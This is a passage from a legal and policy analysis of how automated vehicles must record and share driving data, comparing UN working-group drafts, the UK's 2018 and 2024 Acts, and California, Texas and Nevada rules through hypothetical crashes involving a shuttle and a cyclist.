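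The time-series data cover the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors around a triggering event such as a collision. In February 2026 the working group also approved definitions for detected objects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). This could be the most valuable addition for the cyclist, because a timed list of detected objects would include the unidentified moving object at 1.9 seconds and its reclassification as a cyclist at 0.8 seconds. Neither German law nor the EU regulation requires anyone to store either of these entries.

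Camera images are the other major addition. An early draft left blank whether they were compulsory. A correction of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made them mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In May the drafters removed the remaining brackets from that part of the annex and inserted "Mandatory" in its table. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) confirms that the final June version included these changes. The May list of changes mentions no other interval, so the adopted rule is very probably 7 seconds either side.

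In the seven seconds before it began to brake, the shuttle would have covered about 33 metres. The images should therefore show the approach to the van and the whole of the pass, and an expert could use them to check whether the cyclist was visible before the software registered anything. The images might equally support the company's account.

These records are useful only if something triggers the recording. Late in 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, according to the list of papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Under the EU regulation, time to collision for a vehicle and a cyclist on crossing paths is the vehicle's distance from the cyclist's line of travel divided by the vehicle's speed. At 9.5 metres and 5 metres a second, that is 1.9 seconds, so with a two-second threshold the shuttle would have saved its data even if the cyclist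 had swerved and escaped unhurt.

Such a trigger still depends on the software detecting the other person and predicting that the paths will cross. It may also fire often in a town centre, where people routinely step out a couple of seconds in front of slow vehicles. In March 2026 the working group was still discussing how to define a near miss and how recording one would improve safety, as part of a second phase of work.

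### Perception and action, but not planning

In March 2025, while the UN was still drafting its rules, Chen and Hynd of the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) advised the UK government on what a DSSAD should store. TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation* describes how they identified the data available in an automated vehicle that might serve the recorder's purpose, then worked with collision investigators to decide which mattered most. They recommended saving up to 10 seconds of data before and after an event, and recording perception and action but not planning.

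A crash on a motorway at night shows what that choice preserves and loses. Suppose an automated car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, comes up behind a stationary, unlit van. The perception data show that the car registered the van at 120 metres, and the action data show that it requested hard braking at 45 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay, the car needs about 70 metres to stop, so it hits the van at roughly 68 km/h. If it had braked when it first registered the van, it would have stopped with about 50 metres to spare.

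If the perception data show that the car first detected the van at 45 metres, the car braked as soon as it detected the van. In that case, either the sensors should have detected the van earlier or the car was driving too fast for what they could detect in the dark. Camera images might not settle this, because an unlit van 120 metres away at night may be almost invisible in them. The list of detected objects would be more useful, as would any lidar data, since lidar supplies its own light.

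Perception and action data are enough to tell these two cases apart, but they do not explain why the car in the first case waited two and a half seconds. The planning software may have predicted that the van would move off, which would be a bad mistake. Or it may have planned a lane change and cancelled it when a faster car approached from behind, as a careful human driver might have done. The perception data might include the faster car, and an event log might include the abandoned lane change if the manoeuvre had already begun. If the software had only been evaluating the lane change, an investigator would have to guess why the car waited.

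There are still good reasons to leave planning data out. Planning software may compare many possible paths several times a second, and developers represent those paths differently, so a common format would be hard to write and quickly out of date. Developers also have commercial reasons to protect the details. An injured person often doesn't need planning data, since a long delay before braking can be strong evidence by itself, as in the cyclist's case.

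The case for recording planning data is stronger when the aim is to prevent another crash, because an engineer who doesn't know why the car waited may fix the wrong thing. A company defending itself might also want the data if there was a good reason for the delay. A reasonable compromise would be to save only the path the software chose and its prediction for the object the vehicle hit.

Even that compromise depends on planning being a separate step. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper lists limited visibility into how such a model decides, and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. Such a model may produce no written plan and perhaps no list of detected objects. Investigators would then depend on the images,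 the commands and the vehicle's motion, and rerunning the software might not reproduce what happened. Japan proposed identifying the problems before considering changes to the rules.

### How much data is enough

Industry and accident investigators disagree about how much a recorder should save. In March 2026 the UN working group decided that an updated EDR should take certain measurements ten times a second rather than twice. Industry representatives had objected to the burden of the higher rate, while regulators argued that investigators needed it to reconstruct accidents.

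The shuttle's crash supports the investigators' position. The shuttle braked for 0.4 seconds, which a recorder taking two readings a second could miss entirely, while one taking ten would capture about four readings. This decision concerned the EDR, but the same arithmetic applies to time-series data in a DSSAD.

Whether the volume of data is a serious problem depends on the kind of data. A recorder that stores 100 four-byte measurements ten times a second for 14 seconds would produce only 56 kilobytes. A camera taking ten 300-kilobyte images a second would produce 42 megabytes in the same time, or 750 times as much. Even so, a cheap memory card could store hundreds of such events. Volume becomes a much more serious problem if near misses also trigger a recording. At 20 a day, one camera would fill about 150 gigabytes in six months, mostly with pictures of people who had come to no harm.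 Vehicles with several cameras would need more. The recorder must also keep the most recent seconds of data in temporary memory at all times, because the data it needs to save comes before the event that triggers the recording.

A longer recording window would sometimes help. In May 2026 the UK Department for Transport gave the working group an example from a crash investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driving mode transition information relative to collision investigation* (2026) describes a first alert lasting 5 seconds, a second lasting 8 seconds and a third instructing the driver to put their hands on the wheel. If a crash happened just as the third alert began, a 7-second recording would start partway through the second. A 10-second recording would include only the last two seconds of the first. A timestamped entry for each alert would capture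 warnings like these with less data than half a minute of images.

The UN has assigned the EDR's shortcomings to a new group, whose first meeting was scheduled for 30 November 2026. The Netherlands proposed that the group design an EDR for automated vehicles and look into how to help data survive a fire after a crash, a question the earlier group discussed in February without agreement. The proposal also covers more sensitive triggers, which might let an EDR save data when a vehicle hits something as light as a bicycle.

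## United Kingdom: a named company answers for the driving

If the shuttle had hit the cyclist in a British town, its insurer would have to compensate the cyclist, and a named company would have to answer to a regulator for how the shuttle drove. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation, while the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) mainly covers safety regulation and criminal responsibility. Both apply in England, Wales and Scotland. Unlike German law, neither Act lists the data to record, and the government is still working out what to require. It cannot authorise a vehicle under the 2024 Act until 2027 at the earliest, so nobody has yet had to rely on most of that Act.

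### The insurer pays first

An injured person normally has to prove that a driver was careless before the driver's insurer pays. Section 2 of the 2018 Act removes that step. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable to the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a Department for Transport call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, gives another driver and the vehicle's producer as examples of parties the insurer could recover from.

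The cyclist would still have to prove that the shuttle was driving itself and that it caused the accident. A log of activation times would settle whether it was driving itself. Causation could be harder to prove, because lawyers can argue over whether a vehicle "causes" a crash just by being in the way or only by driving badly. If the court required bad driving, the cyclist would need evidence of the late braking after all.

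The activation log can determine whether the person in the driving seat receives any compensation. According to the Department for Transport, a driver injured while the system was off usually has no injury claim under their own motor policy, and may also pay an excess and lose a no-claims discount. If the system was on and the vehicle caused the crash, the same person can claim compensation from the insurer.

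### Two companies answer to the regulator

Under the 2024 Act, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), which is responsible for making sure the vehicle still meets this test. A public register will name the ASDE, so the cyclist could look up who answers for the shuttle's driving.

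The shuttle also needs a licensed operator, because it can travel with nobody on board who could take over. The operator oversees the journey and deals with problems such as breakdowns. One company can be both ASDE and operator, but in the cyclist's case the ASDE might be the software developer and the operator might be the company that runs the service.

With no driver to prosecute, the regulator looks for a "traffic infraction", meaning anything the vehicle does that would be an offence if a person were in control. The regulator must assume that nobody can prove anything about that hypothetical driver's state of mind. The vehicle's position and the state of the signal might be enough to show that it ran a red light. Whether it passed a van too fast near a side street is more a matter of judgement, and the regulator would want to know what the vehicle had detected.

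The regulator can order the ASDE to fix a problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. It can also issue a redress notice, which may require the ASDE to compensate other road users. In principle, the cyclist could therefore receive money from the ASDE as well as from the insurer, but the regulator decides whether to issue a notice.

The regulator cannot fine the ASDE for an infraction that resulted entirely from the operator breaking its licensing rules. The developer would therefore want a record of the approval if the employee in the control room approved the pass without looking. That record might not shift the blame, because the Department for Transport takes the view that remote assistance should not be safety-critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility. The department also asks what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may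 support at once, which matters for an employee watching six.

### The user-in-charge

Some authorised vehicles will need a person inside who can take over. While the system is engaged, this person is the user-in-charge. They must be awake, fit to drive, licensed and in the driving seat. They do not have to watch the road, and they may use the car's built-in screen but not a handheld phone.

Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, such as careless or dangerous driving. The user keeps a driver's other duties, including insurance and children's seat belts. The immunity has four exceptions. It ends when time runs out on a transition demand, the vehicle's request for the user to take control. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if the user chose to walk away from the vehicle. A user also loses it by tampering with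 the vehicle so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

The vehicle must deal safely with a user who fails to respond to a transition demand, for example by stopping safely. If the offence results from the vehicle's failure to do this, the first exception does not apply and the user remains immune.

### A handover that goes wrong

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, while the user-in-charge watches a film on the built-in screen. The system is not permitted to drive through the roadworks ahead, so the car issues a transition demand, switches off the film and gives the user 10 seconds to take over. The user looks up but does not touch the wheel. About 10 seconds after the demand, the car pulls into the next lane and hits a motorcyclist.

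If the car pulled out 9.5 seconds after the demand, the user is immune and the regulator would look to the ASDE. If it pulled out after 10.5 seconds, the user could face prosecution for careless driving, unless the car had failed to deal safely with the unanswered demand. The user does the same thing in both cases, and the car travels 25 metres in the second between them.

A log that stores whole seconds could not show which version is true. If it puts the demand at 14:05:10 and the start of the lane change at 14:05:20, and the recorder drops fractions of a second, the real interval could be from just over 9 seconds to just under 11. Using the same clock for both entries does not remove this uncertainty, but recording tenths of a second would. The EU regulation for driverless vehicles allows whole-second timestamps. The time of the collision would be a poor substitute for the start of the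 lane change, because the immunity depends on when the offending act happened, and the car pulled out before the collision.

The uncertainty is worse for the user than for the prosecution, because under section 51 anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The ASDE may well hold the data, and it would benefit if the car had pulled out late. To argue that the car mishandled the unanswered demand, however, the user need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

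Suppose the user grabs the wheel after 8 seconds and swerves into the motorcyclist. Once in control, the user is the driver. They keep the immunity only if the offence resulted from something the car did earlier and their driving did not fall below the standard of a careful and competent driver. A court would need to know when the user took control and what the car was doing at that moment, so the log would need to record the user's steering input as well as the demand.

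The criminal case depends on when the transition period ended, but compensation depends on when the human took over. In the first two versions the car was still driving itself, so the insurer would probably owe the motorcyclist compensation under the 2018 Act even if the user had lost the immunity. In the third, a person was driving, so the motorcyclist might have to prove carelessness.

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the period to last at least 10 seconds, but the 2024 Act sets no figure, and the draft of the newer UN rules left it to manufacturers to justify one. The Department for Transport asks whether Britain should set a minimum and whether demands should vary with the situation or the user. If the length can vary, the start time alone will not show when the user's immunity ended. The Act requires a further alert at the end of the period. The Department for Transport's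 *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe this alert as a warning that the immunity is about to end. A timestamp for it would be the simplest evidence of when the period ended.

### What the regulator can demand

Section 5 lets the government set requirements for authorised vehicles and their ASDEs, and section 12 lets it do the same for licensed operators. Under section 14, both sets of rules can require companies to collect data and share it, for a stated purpose, with public authorities or private businesses such as insurers. A company that failed to keep a required log would therefore risk a fine, and an ASDE could also have its vehicle's authorisation suspended. In Germany, by contrast, the ordinance's list of finable offences does not include failure to store the data.

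After an incident, the regulator can also issue an information notice, which can require a company to supply data in a form that does not yet exist, such as a summary of a very large database. This could be useful for sensor logs that only the developer's engineers can interpret. The regulator can also require the company to send someone to answer questions, and it can seek a warrant to search the premises.

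Misleading the regulator about safety is a crime. A company that gives false information or withholds required information can face an unlimited fine. An individual can go to prison for up to five years, or up to 14 if accurate and complete information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. The manager the company nominated as responsible for the information also commits the offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions.

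Anyone who destroys safety information also commits an offence, but only if they intend to keep accurate information from the regulator. Letting a recorder automatically overwrite its oldest entries would not normally meet that condition, so the criminal law does little to preserve a log before the regulator asks for it.

Section 42 makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, for anyone who obtains information under these powers to pass it on or use it for another purpose without legal authority. An insurer that received location data to settle a claim could not use it to set the customer's next premium unless regulations allowed this or the company that supplied the data agreed. There is also a presumption against disclosures that would harm a company's commercial interests.

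These limits protect passengers' privacy, but they could make it harder for the cyclist to obtain the data. Unlike paragraph 7 of Germany's section 1g, the 2024 Act gives injured people no direct right to the data. The cyclist would have to ask the company or insurer, and apply to a court if they refused. The offence in section 42 should not prevent a court from ordering disclosure, because the offence does not cover disclosures that other legislation authorises, and court rules count as legislation for this purpose.

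### Can a claimant use no-blame evidence?

The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate what caused an incident, without deciding who is to blame. They can investigate near misses as well as collisions. They can require people to hand over information or leave evidence untouched, and may interview a witness before the police do. The Department for Transport intends to model them on the branches that investigate air, marine and rail accidents.

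An inspector's report could be the cyclist's best available account of why the shuttle braked late. The inspector cannot express an opinion on liability in the report, but can include findings from which a reader could infer it, such as a flaw in the planning software.

Whether the cyclist could use the report in court is undecided. Parliament left later regulations to settle whether courts may admit the inspectors' reports, the information they gather and evidence about the items they take. Existing practice is mixed. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed a bereaved family to rely on an air accident report in a claim against the pilot, but the rules for marine accidents generally keep such reports out of cases about blame or liability.

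The argument for keeping the inspectors' evidence out of court is that witnesses will say less if their answers could help someone sue them. The Department for Transport plans a firewall that would stop even the regulator from obtaining this evidence. Inspectors could still receive data the regulator had already collected, so companies would not have to supply it twice.

This argument is strong for interviews but weak for recorder data, since a recorder stores the same measurements whether or not a court may later see them. The most sensible rule would protect what people tell the inspectors and leave the original data available to both sides in a claim. The Act already helps a little, because inspectors may take an item away only if copying it would not be enough, so the company should usually still have its log. The Department for Transport asks which purposes should allow inspectors to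 disclose evidence, and what limits should apply to the material they keep.

### Thirty-nine months

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, reviewed the law on automated vehicles for four years and reported in January 2022. In recommendation 73, they proposed that vehicles record at least the date, time and place of each activation and deactivation, each transition demand and each detected collision. They wanted this data kept for 39 months, which covers the usual three years for bringing an injury claim plus three months for retrieving the data and responding. Recommendation 74 would oblige whoever controls the data to give insurers the data they need to decide claims fairly and accurately.

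The government accepted the recommendations in August 2022, but the 2024 Act allows ministers to impose such duties rather than imposing them itself. In the call for evidence, the Department for Transport says it is considering a 39-month retention requirement and will consider making disclosure to insurers mandatory. It notes the cost of storing and protecting the data, and the energy that storage uses.

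Simple timestamps should need little storage. At the 32 entries a day estimated earlier for a busy shuttle, 39 months would produce about 38,000 entries, or less than 4 megabytes at 100 bytes each. Location data is more of a privacy problem than a storage problem, as with Germany's position log.

Keeping records for 39 months would be a great improvement on a log that overwrites itself after 78 days, but some claims would still arrive too late. In England and Wales, a child hit at age ten normally has until their 21st birthday to sue. An adult normally has three years to start a claim and another four months to serve it on the defendant, so a company could first hear of a claim 40 months after the injury. That would be rare, because courts expect claimants to write to the other side before suing.

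The insurer has two years after settling with the victim to sue a manufacturer, so it might sue more than five years after the crash. It would need to copy the data while handling the victim's claim. A better rule would require the company to keep all data about a known injury until the related claims are over, and let it delete routine entries sooner.

It is also unclear which data would have to be kept for 39 months. The Department for Transport distinguishes timestamps for routine events from the time-series data saved around a collision. It expects to require long retention only for data that insurers need. If that included only the timestamps, the cyclist could prove years later that the shuttle had been driving itself, but not that it had braked late.

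### What insurers want, and what the government asked

Insurers want a location recorded with every timestamp and argue that Germany already requires location data. The Department for Transport notes that location might also settle disputes over whether a vehicle was outside the conditions it was designed for. Manufacturers generally support sharing enough data to decide who is liable, but insist that the amount be proportionate.

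Other uses are more sharply disputed. Insurers would like data on crashes that an automated vehicle caused without being hit, and data for pricing policies. If an automated car brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it collide, its log could be the only evidence that it braked for no good reason. However, its recorder might not register a collision, and its owner might not expect an insurer to request their data. The case for access is much weaker for pricing, because no injured person depends on the data.

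In its numbered questions on insurance, the document asks about the risks and opportunities of sharing data, and how to protect privacy when insurers want more data than they need to establish liability. It discusses timestamps, location and retention but asks no numbered question about them, leaving proposals to a later consultation. On incident data, it asks how a company might detect its own vehicles' infractions, how to standardise reports, and which maintenance records to keep. It also asks what obstacles investigators face, giving encryption and proprietary software as possible examples.

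### What is in force

| Subject | Position |
|---|---|
| Insurer's liability under the 2018 Act | In force since 2021, for vehicles on a government list |
| ASDEs, operators and immunity for users-in-charge | Enacted in 2024, but with no practical effect until the government authorises a vehicle |
| Statement of safety principles | Draft, due to go before Parliament in 2027 |
| Recording, retention and insurers' access | Under consideration |
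| Use of inspectors' evidence in court | Left to regulations |

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect. Ministers published a draft on 17 June, according to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that there are ten principles, including one on explainability, and that comments close on 9 September.

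The detailed regulations are also some way off. In February 2026, almost all the 2024 Act's provisions still depended on secondary legislation, according to Wright, Argo and Machin in *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation*. In June, the Department for Transport's page for the call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* (2025), listed no government response. Business Car, a trade publication, reported plans for another consultation in the second half of 2026 and regulations from the second half of 2027.

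Until then, the shuttle could carry passengers in Britain only as part of a trial. The 2024 Act provides for permits that can cover trials, with conditions on collecting and sharing data. But unless the shuttle was on the government's list under the 2018 Act, its insurer would not be directly liable for the crash. The cyclist would have to prove that someone had been careless, using whatever data the trial's organisers had chosen or been told to keep.

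## United States: California's rules and lighter state regimes

California's legislature passed a recording requirement for automated vehicles in 2012, five years before Germany's first one. If a vehicle hits someone while driving itself, it must save the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before the collision. This data is much closer to what the cyclist needs than anything German law or the EU regulation requires. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added many reporting requirements and new powers to demand information. Other states require less, and federal rules fill only some of the gaps.

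### Who regulates what

The US federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and their equipment, and its regulator, NHTSA, can order recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic rules and decide most questions about who pays for an injury. An automated driving system (ADS) does not fit this division well because it is both equipment and driver.

Once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state cannot keep a different standard for it. No federal standard prescribes how an ADS must drive, so states have a lot of room to regulate that. NHTSA's regulations override California's statute, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 38750*, where the two conflict. Complying with a federal standard does not by itself protect a company from an injury claim, but the US Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) that federal rules can block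 a claim that would undermine them.

The California statute does not settle who would compensate the cyclist. It requires the manufacturer to have $5 million in insurance or equivalent security. It also defines the "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. Under the definitions in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a passenger may summon the vehicle and enter a destination but does not engage the technology. The operator of a robotaxi is therefore more likely to be the company running the service than a passenger who presses a start button. In a privately owned driverless car, the operator would probably be the owner who switched the system on.

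The cyclist would have to claim in negligence or product liability. California's courts are relatively generous to people who allege a defective design. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would be harder without data from the seconds before the crash. Unlike paragraph 7 of Germany's section 1g, section 38750 gives injured people no right to the data, so the cyclist's lawyer would have to use discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other.

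### Thirty seconds before the collision

The statute requires a recording mechanism separate from any other required by law. The mechanism must store the data in a read-only format until someone extracts them with an external device, and the data must be kept for three years after the collision. The rule covers any collision with a vehicle, object or person, including a light bump against a bicycle that might not trigger an ordinary crash recorder.

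At 18 km/h, the shuttle covers 150 metres in 30 seconds. The data should include its approach to the van, the start of the pass and the moment, 1.9 seconds before contact, when the shuttle first detected a moving object.

The statute does not define "autonomous technology sensor data", so it is less clear how much the recorder must store about that moment. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the recorder as storing technical information about the sensors' "status and operation", which could mean little more than whether each camera was working. Another part of the same rules requires sensor data for every vehicle function that the ADS controls. The broader reading is more sensible, because an investigator would have little use for a record, kept for three years, that showed only that a camera was on. Even under that reading, the wording covers what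 the sensors detected but not necessarily how the software interpreted it. An expert might have to run the same version of the software on the stored data to find out when it recognised a cyclist.

The required recording can also end too soon, because the statute covers only data from before the initial impact. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the person 20 feet, and the statute did not require data from the dragging.

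Another gap concerns crashes just after the system switches off. In October 2021, a test car run by the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly's background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), NHTSA traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors in the software. The recording duty applies to a collision that happens while the vehicle is in autonomous mode. Read literally, it would not cover a crash like Pony.ai's, although an investigator would want the data from before the shutdown.

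Three years is a reasonable retention period for most claims, since an adult in California normally has two years to sue over an injury. As in Britain, a child could still sue after the data is gone. A lawsuit could also be served after the data is gone, since California allows up to three years for service after filing. The statute also does not specify who must preserve the data. The manufacturer has to certify that the vehicle has the recorder, but a private owner might sell the wreck with the only copy still inside.

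### The reports required since 2026

California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, after an informal draft in 2024 and three formal rounds of comment. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), calls them the most comprehensive in the country. One set of rules covers testing and the other covers deployment, meaning operation on public roads outside a testing programme. Both place the reporting duties on the manufacturer, which can be a company that installs its driving system in another maker's car.

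| Event | During testing | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Copy of the federal crash report, by the federal deadline | Same |
| System failure after which a person took over | Monthly | Quarterly, for Level 3 vehicles |
| Driverless vehicle stuck in a traffic lane | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No routine report |
| Miles driven in autonomous mode | Monthly | Quarterly |

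The monthly duties begin in late August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. For privately owned vehicles, manufacturers can omit the time, place and vehicle identification number from their reports on failures and stuck vehicles. This protects owners' privacy but makes the reports less useful for investigating a particular incident.

The braking report comes closest to recording why a vehicle acted. It covers braking that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The manufacturer must give the type of object the system perceived, its distance and how fast the gap was closing. One permitted answer is "no recognized object", so the report would show when a car brakes for no apparent reason. This matters because rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle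 crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study that the California State Assembly paper cites.

The shuttle's braking would not qualify. The shuttle slowed by only about 2 metres per second in 0.4 seconds, probably on a street with a lower speed limit. More importantly, the report is meant to identify vehicles that brake too hard, and the shuttle braked too late. None of these reports would include a vehicle that failed to brake when it should have, unless it hit something or a system failure was involved.

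Because the shuttle did hit someone, the DMV could ask for more. Under California DMV's deployment rules, it can request data from the 30 seconds before a collision, including:

- the distance and relative speed of objects in the vehicle's path
- the vehicle's own speed and acceleration
- the acceleration, braking and steering commands that the ADS issued
- camera footage showing how the system tracked objects

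These data would show the delay between registering the cyclist and requesting hard braking. Planning data and the control-room employee's approval are not on the list, but the list only gives examples, so the department could ask for both.

The cyclist might then obtain some of this material from the DMV. Companies must supply a redacted version of what they submit and justify each redaction, and the public may be able to get that version under the state's public records law. However, the cyclist most needs the footage and tracking data, which a company is also most likely to call trade secrets.

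### What the department gave up

The old testing rules required companies to report their "disengagements" each year. These were the times when a vehicle left autonomous mode because the technology failed or a person had to take over for safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave little insight into safety. Companies had argued that they were reporting many routine and precautionary takeovers, and the department agreed. A testing company now reports only takeovers in response to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. It must report these even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened.

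The new measure may miss cases in which a person rescues the vehicle from a bad decision, which the old count captured along with a lot of noise. If a test driver had been on board the shuttle and had braked in time to save the cyclist, the old definition would have required the company to report the takeover because it was needed for safety. Under the new definition, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned, since the sensors and brakes worked and the software behaved as designed. The DMV could reply that the definition includes "degraded" performance, but only if it learned of the incident.

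The DMV also dropped a draft requirement that companies applying to change a driverless testing permit describe every factor that contributed to each hard-braking event and any steps they took to fix the cause. It did so because staff would have had to collect and review the descriptions by hand. It noted that it could still investigate any incident by requesting information.

That seems a reasonable compromise for braking events, because a company that had to explain thousands of them would probably write thousands of near-identical paragraphs. But the department will get an explanation only if someone there notices a pattern and asks. Reports of system failures during testing must still describe the cause in language that a non-technical reader can follow.

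The department accepted some objections but not others. It kept large automated trucks off most local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, but it no longer requires companies to list every route. It also defended its plan to let outside experts review a company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Contracts would require those experts to keep trade secrets confidential. Companies now need only describe the evidence instead of submitting all of it, and they no longer have to send an update within ten business days of a material change.

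### One illegal turn

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic rule. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, created the notice, which goes to the manufacturer regardless of who the vehicle's legal operator is.

If an empty robotaxi turns left past a no-left-turn sign and an officer pulls it over, the officer fills in a form confirming that the automated system was engaged and listing the alleged violation, date, time, place and licence plate. The officer leaves the form with the vehicle's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene.

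The company finds the notice when the car returns to its depot at 2 a.m. on Saturday. It has 72 hours from receipt, until 2 a.m. on Tuesday, to send the DMV the notice or information about the incident. If the officer had marked the notice for priority review because the turn looked dangerous, the deadline would be 2 a.m. on Sunday. Counting from receipt gives a company a small incentive not to check the glovebox for notices. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), counts the 72 hours from when the officer issues the notice, but it lets the department set a different period.

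After a traffic stop, the rules do not require the officer to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the department may depend on the company to report its own violation. If the officer had seen the turn but not stopped the car, the police would have had to send copies to both the company and the DMV within 72 hours. The California State Assembly paper points out that police have no clear way to check whether a company has passed a notice on. Requiring police to send the DMV a copy in every case would solve this with little extra work.

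If the DMV then wants to know why the car turned, it can ask for the same kinds of sensor data, driving commands and tracked camera footage as after a collision. The rule also covers audio and video from the start of the traffic stop to the end of the officer's visit, but that recording starts after the turn. The department could also ask for earlier footage, if it still exists. The statute requires the recorder to save data only from before a collision, and this car hit nothing. The notice rule sets no retention period either, so a company that overwrites its logs every day might have nothing left to send.

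The DMV can also send a preliminary information notice to establish the basic facts of an incident, or a request for information to make a more substantial inquiry. Neither has a fixed deadline, but the company must make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time, which depends on the issue and the amount of information requested. The DMV can set a shorter time limit for a preliminary notice if it suspects an imminent hazard. The deployment rules give running a red light as an example.

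Through either route, the DMV can ask for the software version, the factors that led to the incident, what the company has done about it and every other incident of the same type. The other incidents could be the most revealing, because they could help distinguish faults that a single officer at the junction could not tell apart. If the company's map lacked the no-left-turn sign, every car in the fleet may have been making the same turn for weeks. A camera that misread the sign once, despite a correct map, would be a different and perhaps smaller problem.

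### A restriction instead of a fine

The notice carries no set penalty and creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can dispute it. But the DMV can use what it learns to restrict the company's permit. It can limit the fleet's size, area or hours, bar the fleet from driving on certain roads or in certain weather, or require a person in the vehicle. For the illegal turn, a proportionate response would be to keep the fleet away from that junction until the company corrects the map.

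The department must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit, but it can act at once if there is an imminent hazard. It can also act against a company that gives misleading information or fails to answer a request on time. The company can ask for a hearing and can have a restriction lifted by showing how it fixed the problem. These powers give the information requests some force despite their vague deadlines.

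An earlier version of AB 1777 would have sent violations to traffic court. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, opposed this. Writing for the council, Jasperson (2024) explained in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024* that traffic penalties are designed for individuals. A court can suspend a driver's licence or take unpaid fines from wages, but neither sanction clearly works against a manufacturer. Unpaid tickets might pile up while the vehicle kept making the same mistake. The council preferred a DMV process that would alert manufacturers sooner, and it dropped its opposition once the legislature removed the courts from the bill.

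Jasperson's argument is strong in practical terms, because a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company with a large fleet, while losing access to part of a city would be expensive. The argument is less convincing as a reason to have no fixed consequence at all. A human driver who collects enough violations loses their licence under known rules, but neither companies nor the public can tell how many notices will lead to a restriction.

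According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had taken action against only two manufacturers since it began authorising automated vehicles, which gives some reason for doubt. This may be partly because it had no formal option short of suspension or revocation. When it wanted Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023, it needed Cruise's agreement. The new restrictions give it intermediate options, so the lack of such options would no longer explain inaction. Their use would be more predictable if a set number of notices per million miles triggered a review.

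### Texas, Nevada and Arizona

Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 automated-vehicle crashes in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas and fewer than 100 in each other state, according to the same paper. These figures mostly reflect where the fleets operate. Many of the country's crashes therefore happen under lighter rules than California's.

A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, even if someone else owns the vehicle. Texas also requires a recording device, but a device qualifies if the manufacturer installed it to provide information after an accident and it records any one of several things, such as location, steering, or speed and direction. A recorder that stored only the shuttle's position would pass, although the cyclist could learn almost nothing from it about why the shuttle braked late. Reading the data generally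 requires the owner's consent or a court order.

Texas tightened its rules in 2025. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. It must certify that its vehicles meet the legal conditions and supply a plan for dealing with emergency services. The Texas motor vehicle department can restrict or suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas's permit rules are now closer to California's, but Texas does not require the monthly and quarterly reports that California does.

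Nevada became the first state to authorise automated vehicles, in 2011. Its 2012 regulations treated the person who engages the system as the operator, whether or not that person is in the vehicle. They also required sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision to be kept for three years, as California's statute does. Under a 2017 Nevada law, a company testing automated vehicles must report a crash within ten business days if it injures someone or causes more than $750 of damage.

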